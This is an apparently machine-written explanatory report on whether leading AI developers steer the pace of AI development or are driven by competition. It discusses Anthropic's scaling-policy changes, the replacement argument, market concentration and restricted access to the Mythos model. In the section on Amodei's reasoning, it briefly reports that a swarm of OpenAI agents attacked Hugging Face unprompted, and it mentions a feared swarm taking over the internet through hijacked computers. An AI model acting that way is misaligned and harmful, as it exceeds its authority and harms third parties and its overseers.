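# Do leading AI developers steer the race, or does the race steer them?

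## What the question asks and who it is about

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and people who follow them disagree about how much freedom those companies have. Some think the companies, and the few people who run them, decide much of how AI develops. Others think each company has to keep up with its rivals and has little say over the pace.

Dario Amodei's position in 2026 shows why the two accounts are hard to reconcile. He runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and in November raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Yet in July he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company, and each country, is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI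 research. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed a slowdown in three steps and committed Anthropic to one of them. The other two needed the rest of the industry and governments. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman renewed the call in November.

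These executives said the race put pressure on them, but not that it made slowing down impossible. Altman remarked in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law before addressing safety, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The executives asked for a slowdown that their rivals would join.

The constraint view holds that competition leaves each developer few workable options. The concentrated-power view holds that a few firms, and the people who run them, decide much of how AI develops. One person can hold both views. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that Altman has warned that a single person or company could end up with power over AI, and that he has also complained that pausing for safety puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. The two worries call for different remedies. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the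 future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman count competition as a protection against concentrated power, but each added competitor is also another firm that might press ahead while others pause.

### The developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. "Near" has no agreed cut-off, and observers draw the line in different places. Berkowitz counts four "biggest" labs: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup from a small technical site, has three big American labs and leaves SpaceXAI out. The Hindi newspaper behind Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) also follows four companies, but its fourth is Meta. As of December 2026 a reasonable list is:

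- Anthropic, which makes Claude and earns almost all its revenue from AI
- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it
- Google, which makes Gemini, mostly through its laboratory Google DeepMind
- Meta, which makes Muse
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok and which Elon Musk heads
- some way behind them, the Chinese companies Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and DeepSeek

The order within the list depends on how the models are measured. In late October Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines many capability tests into one index, gave Anthropic's best model 58 points, OpenAI's 57, Google's 50 and Moonshot's 46. All three American companies then released new models. By the end of November Anthropic's newest model led the index at its most expensive setting and tied with its main rivals at 62 points at a lower one, as Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart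 But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The order is different when users choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In the last full week of November, their votes put three Google models on top and Meta's fourth, with no OpenAI model in the top ten. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports this ranking and cautions that such votes reflect taste more than ability.

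SpaceXAI and the Chinese firms are the borderline cases. SpaceXAI's models do not stand out in either ranking, but the company owns enough computing power to rent some to a rival. Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers trail American ones by six to seven months. That gap keeps them off a list of leaders, but it is small enough that anyone planning a slowdown has to take them into account.

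All these firms run on much the same cycle. A developer raises capital, spends it on computing power, trains models and sells access to them. The revenue, and the hope of more, attracts the next round of capital. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, Hindustan Times reports, and since late 2025 it has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Adding contracts that Anthropic has only planned or could still cancel nearly doubles that total, which is probably why *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts it at roughly $800 billion. Models also become outdated quickly. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old.

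Unlike Anthropic, Google and Meta enter the cycle with income from other businesses. The firms are also less separate than rivals in most industries. Google and Amazon each own part of Anthropic, supply it and resell its products.

### Race, and what a developer can decide

In this report, a race is a contest in which each developer gains by being ahead of the others, so the faster one firm moves, the more another loses by being cautious. A developer that spends an extra month on testing, for example, loses more if its rivals move quickly in that month. Many industries are competitive without this effect. A bakery that opens an hour later to clean its ovens loses about an hour's trade, however fast the bakery across the street improves its bread.

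A race in this sense need not have a single winner, because five firms can all survive and still lose ground to one another when they are cautious. Altman and Brockman, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, do link a race to a single winner when they contrast a competitive industry "in which many companies can succeed" with a race for one "sole winner". A fast pace also does not prove by itself that firms are compelled to race. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released twelve models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, by Amar Ujala's count, but firms that were racing by choice might have done the same.

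Six decisions are at issue, and developers made versions of all of them in 2026.

- When to train. Anthropic put off the start of pretraining for its next model, the long and costly first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes.
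- When to release. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, by Amodei's own account, which the newsletter article Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* relays.
- To whom. Anthropic sells one model in two versions. Fable 5.2 is open to any customer. Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, goes only to organisations that Anthropic has verified and to some of its corporate clients.
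- How much to spend on safety. UA.News reports that dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees are in the course of moving.
- Whether to publish. OpenAI has promised to make public its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the figure would be useful to competitors.
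- Whether to seek rules, and which ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law with five elements, among them outside audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Decisions about training should be considered separately from decisions about release, though people often lump them together. A firm that delays a release can still use the finished model for its own research, so the technology may advance as fast as before. For this reason, ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause, which halts progress and resumes it later. He describes pacing as choosing a speed, faster when safeguards are in good order and slower when they are not, and adds that nobody yet knows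 how to put this into practice.

Some of the decisions are also easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can see when a model goes on sale and at what price. On Anthropic's training delay, Tech Trenches makes the sceptic's point that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts.

### Three meanings of "power"

The examples above show that the options exist. They don't show what the firm gave up by using them, or whether using them changed anything in the wider world. People tend to use the word "power" without separating these questions.

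In the weakest sense of the word, developers "steer" if they have a choice about what they do. The Times of Israel writes that the leading companies could "in theory" slow their models' progress at any time. No law requires Anthropic to begin a training run in November.

To survive a delay, a developer needs to keep its customers and its investors' confidence, and to pay for the computing power it has reserved even if it doesn't use it. In this report, a firm's room to choose is the set of actions it could take and still survive as a leading developer. This standard is demanding. A company could stop training new models and stay solvent for a while on income from the old ones, but it would no longer be one of the firms the question is about. The standard is also vague in borderline cases. It is unclear whether a firm that slips from first place to third for half a year has survived as a leader,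 so two people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about its room to choose.

Whether a company can change the outcome is a separate question from whether it can afford to act differently. A company with a large advertising business might easily afford to sit out a year, but AI might develop at almost the same speed without it. Another firm might be able to change a great deal by one act, such as keeping a discovery secret, but be unable to afford it.

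The answer depends on which outcome one has in mind, so anyone who calls a firm powerful or powerless should name the outcome. Amodei separates whether to build AI from how to build it, and argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how it is built. A developer might thus have a good deal of influence over how its own models behave, but little over when the world first gets models that capable.

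### One firm, the leading firms, the state

Who acts matters as much as what they do. One firm can act by itself, the leading firms can act together, and a state can act on all the firms it has power over. Amodei's September plan roughly follows this division. Acting by itself, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some such agreements are legally difficult. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

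Unilateral restraint means that one developer slows, delays or withholds its work with no promise that others will do the same. A common rule is a limit that binds all competing developers, by law or by enforceable agreement. Its appeal is that a cautious firm does not fall behind by obeying it. Amodei wants such a rule in statute because, he writes, "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reprints this line from his second essay.

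Much of what happened in 2026 falls between these two definitions. Anthropic promised to let evaluators in, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. After that, Anthropic's restraint was no longer strictly unilateral, but neither company could hold the other to its word. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each still has a reason not to. He says each company lacks assurance that the other will not take advantage.

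States can be in the same position. An American law that limits every American developer is a common rule for Anthropic and OpenAI. For the US government, it is restraint by only one country, because the law doesn't reach Alibaba and DeepSeek. Whether a rule is common therefore depends on who counts as a competitor.

The meanings of power apply at each level, though the obstacles differ:

| Who acts | Is the option open? | Can they afford it? | Would the outcome change? |
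|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Usually, within its contracts and the law | Would customers, investors and staff stay? | Would a rival get there soon afterwards? |
| The leading firms together | Does competition law allow the agreement? | Could each trust the others to keep to it? | Would firms outside the agreement catch up? |
| A state | Does it have the authority and the votes? | Would it accept the loss of growth, or of its lead over other states? | Would developers abroad carry on? |

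A single company can have considerable power over its customers but much less over when a new capability becomes available. Anthropic decides who may buy Mythos 5.2, what a buyer must prove first and what price it pays. Now suppose that three firms are working towards the same new capability and would put it on sale in March, May and June. If only the March firm waits a year, customers get the capability in May, two months later than planned. If only the May firm waits, customers still get it in March. If all three wait a year, customers get it twelve months later.

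If firm *i* would be ready at date *tᵢ* and delays by *dᵢ*, the capability arrives at the smallest of the sums *tᵢ* + *dᵢ*. Acting alone, the first firm can delay the capability by at most its lead over the next firm, and Amodei, quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". This calculation treats the rivals' dates as fixed, which is a strong assumption. A rival that learns from the leader's products would arrive later if the leader waited, and one that saw an opening might hurry.

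## The case that competition leaves developers little choice

A developer that can delay a new capability by only a few months gains little by waiting and may lose customers. This is the core of the constraint view, and many of the people who hold it work for the developers.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, including the heads of science at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, which they think the world still lacks. They did not ask their employers to slow down. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, added that no individual actor "is willing to stop unilaterally". But unwillingness alone does not show that competition leaves developers little choice. A firm may refuse to stop because stopping would ruin it, or only because it would rather not lose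 money. Another signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved, so he seems to think they have some freedom to act.

In his September essay, Amodei says he wants more time to work on safety, though he thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce such risks. But that is several times the lead he says any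 American developer has, so Anthropic can't gain that much time by waiting alone. A coordinated slowdown could provide it, and he adds that the developers would keep their commercial advantage and the United States its lead.

### How the pressure reaches a decision

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and its safety team asks for three more months of testing. Anthropic's prospectus, which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives some idea of what its managers would have to weigh.

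Developers considering a three-month delay would think of customers first. Models less than six months old bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, so three months is a large part of a model's best earning time. Customers mostly pay by use and can take their work elsewhere. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45 percent in the third, according to Yeni Şafak, and Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a run of models that users liked less than OpenAI's. This gives some support to the claim that weaker models lose sales, though revenue still grew by almost half in three months.

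Lost revenue then makes it harder to pay for computing power. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises the prospectus's warning that many infrastructure costs are fixed while revenue varies with use, so slower growth could strain the company's cash and raise the risk of default. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is running, which Anthropic expected to happen in December, and the company must pay whether or not it has a new model to sell.

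A three-month delay would not bankrupt Anthropic, though. Mowshowitz finds $131 billion of cash on hand in the prospectus, enough to pay the SpaceXAI bill for about three and a half years. The longer-term pressure comes from Anthropic's firm commitments, which equal nearly 13 years of revenue at the early-2026 rate. It can meet them comfortably only if its revenue multiplies, so it can afford a single delay but might not be able to afford always being slower than its competitors.

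Investors react to the same expectations. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in October, partly because of slower growth. The supposed effect on researchers is harder to establish. The usual claim is that the best people want to work on the best models, with plenty of computing power, and will leave a firm that falls behind, but some leave because they object to the race. In *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Kim describes how Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September before his stock options vested because he thought both companies were racing irresponsibly.

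Using AI to build better AI adds a competitive pressure that applies less to other industries. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's business plan depends on doing this, and the company states in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A developer with a weaker model would then also have a weaker tool for building the next one, so a small delay could grow into a large one. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors. These statements show what Anthropic thinks could happen but little about how likely it is, because companies that go public commonly disclose a long list of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

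Governments add to the pressure mainly by declining to limit the competition. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. A government that fears a foreign lead is unlikely to impose a common rule on its own firms. Amodei shares that fear. He wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and thinks any slowdown must keep China from overtaking the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

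In the example, testing is the easiest thing for the managers to cut, because it delays the first sale of a finished model. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) call race dynamics a "risk amplifier" because they push firms to deploy systems before testing them adequately, which makes every other kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

### The replacement argument

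All of this explains why restraint is costly to a firm. It doesn't explain why a firm that cares about safety shouldn't pay the cost anyway. For that, holders of the constraint view rely on a moral argument: if we stop, a less careful firm will take our place. Anthropic has used it to explain its own policy. The steps are roughly these:

1. If one developer stops, its rivals carry on at about the speed they would have gone anyway.
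2. At least one rival is close enough to reach the same capabilities soon.
3. That rival takes less care than the developer that stopped.
4. A developer that falls behind loses its means of making AI safer, such as research on the strongest models and influence over other firms and governments.
5. So a careful developer that stops alone leaves the world less safe than if it had carried on.

People often make the more modest claim that a developer achieves nothing by stopping alone, which needs only the first two premises. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, seems to have had this in mind when he said, in an interview that Futurism quotes, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. The claim that stopping does harm also requires the rival to be less careful. Any developer can say this about its rivals, but it can't be true for the one with the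 weakest safeguards.

I would put most of the weight on the first premise, that rivals keep their speed.

If rivals would slow down when the leader stops, stopping gains time even if those rivals are careless. Amodei concedes in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leader's progress speeds up its rivals, stopping may slow them down. Nobody has observed a leading developer stop for long enough to know whether this happens.

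The argument is also about stopping, or at least falling well behind. A firm that delays for less time than its lead stays ahead and keeps its research and influence. So even if every premise holds, a developer may have room for a month of extra testing.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause training whether or not anyone else did. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. The original rules required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place before going further with a model that had reached specified dangerous capabilities. According to the 2023 text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became too capable for the existing safeguards.

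Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, was more detailed. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). If Anthropic could not put these in place immediately, it would use interim measures. If those were also inadequate, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the required security was ready.

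Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reasoning was that the extra risk it added "would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the exception covered only an "extreme emergency" in 2023 and that the second version of the policy broadened it. They add that many people took the pause promise to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

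Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the general promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of steps it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says of the industry-wide steps that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training; withdraw the model if interim measures fail | No general promise to pause; delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
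| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Anthropic keeps them whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required before AI could dramatically speed up AI research | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Reports | Summaries of safety assessments when a model goes on sale | A report on overall risk every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |
| Future safety work | Stricter levels, largely undefined | A public roadmap of goals that do not bind the company |

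The main reason Anthropic gives for changing its policy is a collective action problem, much like a prisoner's dilemma among several companies. Its version of the replacement argument is that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it acted because it expected pressure, before any rival had forced it to choose.

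The accompanying announcement by Anthropic (2026) gives a more complicated account. Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others of the danger. The US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for a company to build alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers its highest standard of security "currently not possible" even with a company's best efforts. This last difficulty would exist even without rivals, but competition affected how Anthropic responded to it. The old policy required a pause if a safeguard was impossible, and Anthropic was not prepared to pause while others continued.

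Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also thought the old rules gave it a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly measures. They preferred an honest, weaker promise to a strong one that the company would not keep. But a pause would have drawn far more public attention to the danger than a report can, and they feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

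### Promises to pause if others do

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. The promises apply mainly to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
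- If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will match their level of safety and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic thus promises to use a clear lead for safety, but it does not promise to fall behind. American developers are only months apart, so it may seldom have such a lead. Anthropic also promises to match careful competitors, but if every developer promised only that, each could wait for the others to become careful first, and none would have to do anything to keep its promise. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still lists the appendix with these commitments.

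Early in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does too. But Anthropic has since chosen on its own to delay its next training run, which suggests that it is a little more willing to act alone than its statements imply.

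In November Amodei also promised, without mentioning rivals, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is consistent with the replacement argument, because a careful developer is better than a careless one only if care makes a difference. But it means that a great deal depends on Amodei's confidence that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

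### The objection that the firms chose to race

Critics reply that the race is a convenient excuse for companies that chose to enter it and are benefiting from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that Anthropic is currently winning the race its chief executive, Dario Amodei, deplores. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure is dangerous, and concludes that laws should change the incentives and that companies should not be left to police themselves.

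The history gives the critics some support. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* recounts that Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, early predecessors of ChatGPT, and that several other future founders of Anthropic worked on them too. They then founded another competitor. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that they did so because they believed a company can't lead on safety through theory alone and has to build advanced models itself.

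Choosing to enter a race doesn't make it easy to leave, just as someone who takes out a loan freely still has to repay it. But the objection is stronger when it concerns recent choices. Anthropic finalised its agreements with SpaceXAI between May and October 2026, partly in the same months that Amodei signed the July statement and wrote his first essay. Those contracts now make slowing down more expensive. Holders of the constraint view can answer that Anthropic had to sign because a firm without enough computing power would fall behind. That may be right, but the size of the contracts isn't enough to show it without evidence that Anthropic would have fallen behind with a smaller commitment.

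Amodei replies that staying out would not have prevented AI, whereas a careful company at the front can change how everyone builds it. He calls this a "race to the top", as opposed to a race to the bottom, where rivals cut safeguards to keep up. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and customers and the press may reward good practice. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He bases this on his own experience and gives no figures.

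The idea has some independent support. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's after 2023, and note that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic adds that some companies also introduced filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic was the first to publish such a framework, so it likely had some influence, though the timing doesn't prove that it caused all of these changes. But the practices that spread were mostly ones a company could afford. Anthropic says that it met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost, and that the thresholds mostly failed to build the agreement about risks that it had hoped for.

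The race to the top is also hard to reconcile with the replacement argument. It requires a leading firm to have considerable influence over its rivals, while the replacement argument requires those rivals to carry on much as before if that firm stops. Both can be true if a leader influences how its rivals build AI but not how fast. That is harder to maintain given Amodei's concession that leading accelerates the field, since it means a leader can at least speed its rivals up. He would have to say that rivals speed up when Anthropic advances but don't slow down when it waits. This is possible, since they keep what they have already learned from Anthropic and still compete with one another.

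## The case that a few developers hold the power

Few companies can afford to enter the race, and those already in it make decisions that many other people must accept. Economists who think power is concentrated worry about monopoly. Critics of corporate power object that private firms have set the direction of a whole field, and some AI safety researchers fear that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power.

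### Why there are so few leaders

When *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), by the economists Korinek and Vipra, examined the market, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, which had been far ahead only a year earlier, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra saw little reason to worry if competition stayed that fierce, but they thought several features of the technology favoured firms that were already large.

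The most familiar of these is the fixed cost of training. A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it later serves, and running the finished model is comparatively cheap. If training costs *F* and serving each customer costs *c*, the average cost per customer with *q* customers is *c* + *F*/*q*. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving a customer for a year costs $50. A developer with 10 million customers must charge each $150 to break even, while one with 50 million must charge only $70. The larger firm can therefore make money at a price of $100, at which the smaller one would lose money. It can also spread the cost over many industries, because the same model can check computer code, edit text and plan holidays.

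Training costs have also been rising fast. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models has roughly tripled every year. Suppose an industry earns $60 billion a year before training costs, its firms share this equally, and each has to spend $10 billion on training to keep up. The industry can support six firms, but only four if training costs triple while earnings double. The number rises if earnings grow faster than costs, and Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would grow faster. They compare the situation to the early years of digital platforms, when many firms lost money for a long time until a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

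Cheaper training methods or a newcomer with enough money would weaken this advantage. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months one of its models ranked third in a comparison based on users' votes. Korinek and Vipra conclude that anyone willing to spend enough can challenge the leaders. xAI's success is less reassuring to people who worry about corporate power, because Musk already controlled a large social network.

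Control of chips and data centres favours the leaders too. A firm that has reserved scarce computing power keeps it from others and may also find it easier to hire researchers. New factories, subsidies and chips that developers design themselves, as Google does, could ease the shortage.

But the shortage also gives suppliers power over developers, so the powerful firms in AI include some that don't train the best models. Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. Suppliers are also buying into developers. Anthropic planned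 to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Feedback from users seems to matter less. In principle, a popular model generates data that its developer can use to improve it, which attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra doubt that this is the main source of improvement, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can even benefit if extra data soon stops helping. They take habit more seriously, since people who are used to one model are slow to try another. Common technical standards would make switching easier, and data-sharing rules would help newcomers, though such rules can conflict with privacy law. Anthropic's business customers don't seem very attached to its models, since its growth slowed when users preferred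 OpenAI's.

### When the best model helps build the next

Korinek and Vipra call the use of AI to build better AI an "intelligence feedback loop" and think it could let one laboratory pull further and further ahead. In 2024 the effect was just beginning. By mid-2026, AI models were producing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead in capability could become a large one even if the time gap between the leader and its rival stays the same. If two firms follow the same growth curve three months apart, and capability grows at a constant percentage rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays the same. If the growth rate keeps rising, the ratio increases, because the leader makes more progress in each three-month period than in the one before.

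A simple curve of this kind makes capability proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current date and *T* is the date at which the curve would become infinite. A firm with a lead of *τ* is then 1 + *τ*/(*T* − *t*) times as capable as its rival. With a three-month lead, it is 1.25 times as capable twelve months before *T*, twice as capable three months before, and four times as capable one month before. No real process follows such a curve to its end, and being four times as capable on some measure might not bring four times the profit or influence. The feedback loop also weakens if each advance is so much harder to find than the last that better tools can't make up the difference.

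Korinek and Vipra suggest publishing research and giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' best models, but both measures make it harder to keep dangerous models away from people who might misuse them. Korinek and Vipra accept that safety should take priority over competition if AI becomes dangerous enough. A developer that withholds a model for good reasons but keeps using it in its own research may therefore increase its lead.

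### Who chose the direction

Myers West's early 2024 essay, *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, describes a form of power that firms can have even while they compete fiercely. Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry. She argues that a handful of companies have influenced AI research for more than a decade, including which careers researchers pursue, what leading conferences reward and what counts as cutting-edge. On her account, the firms competing to build ever larger models also helped make size the goal, and only they can supply the resources this requires.

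The movement of researchers into companies supports this view. Korinek and Vipra cite a rise in the share of AI PhDs who go into industry, from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022. Myers West says AI could change direction again, as it did when researchers moved from expert systems, which follow rules people write, to neural networks. She puts her hope in national regulators and coordinated global governance.

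Her account leaves out how well larger models have worked. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computing power used in training and a model's performance. Companies with quite different businesses might also have acted on those results. The large technology firms could pursue this approach because they already had the money and data centres, but that doesn't show that a better approach was available.

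### Who gets a dangerous model

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American companies it had chosen, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 other organisations it did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Those organisations could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool, while everyone else had to wait for access.

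Large American banks received Anthropic's Mythos model before European ones. CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reports that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have it so that competition stayed fair. Governments also had to wait. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that POLITICO contacted, only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to test it, though Britain's AI Security Institute had. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told POLITICO he found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle such risks.

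Canada's government got access to Anthropic's Mythos model in June, when the company expanded the list of organisations with access from about 50 to about 200. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* remarks that the country still depends on the will of an American company. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work on frontier AI in the name of safety, and he proposes a shared research effort with enough resources to compete with them.

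Developers also decide what their models refuse to do. A biologist whose work triggers the safeguards in Fable 5.2 may need Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic decides whether the biologist's organisation qualifies for access.

Outsiders know least about the models that stay inside a company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is about this internal use, which can put a firm's most capable system in the hands of a few employees. Developers have a lot of discretion over such use. For example, during the months when Anthropic kept Mythos from general release, it could decide how its own staff used the model.

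Anthropic's control over access had limits. In June, it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after a US government order, according to *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026), which also reports a lawsuit against the government over its restriction of foreign access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access, while some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept the preview version. By 27 June, Anthropic had clearance to restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations, according to *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (Euronews, 2026).

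So a government that is willing to intervene can overrule a developer in its country. But the order changed less for the Europeans than it might seem, because it only moved the decision from an American company to the American government.

### Who controls the company

Anthropic's seven co-founders can together outvote its public investors on general shareholder matters. The company began trading on 19 November 2026, when its valuation reached $2.01 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Public investors own Class A shares, which together carry 49.9 percent of the votes on those matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. One special share carries the other 50.1 percent. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders, each with one vote on how to use it.

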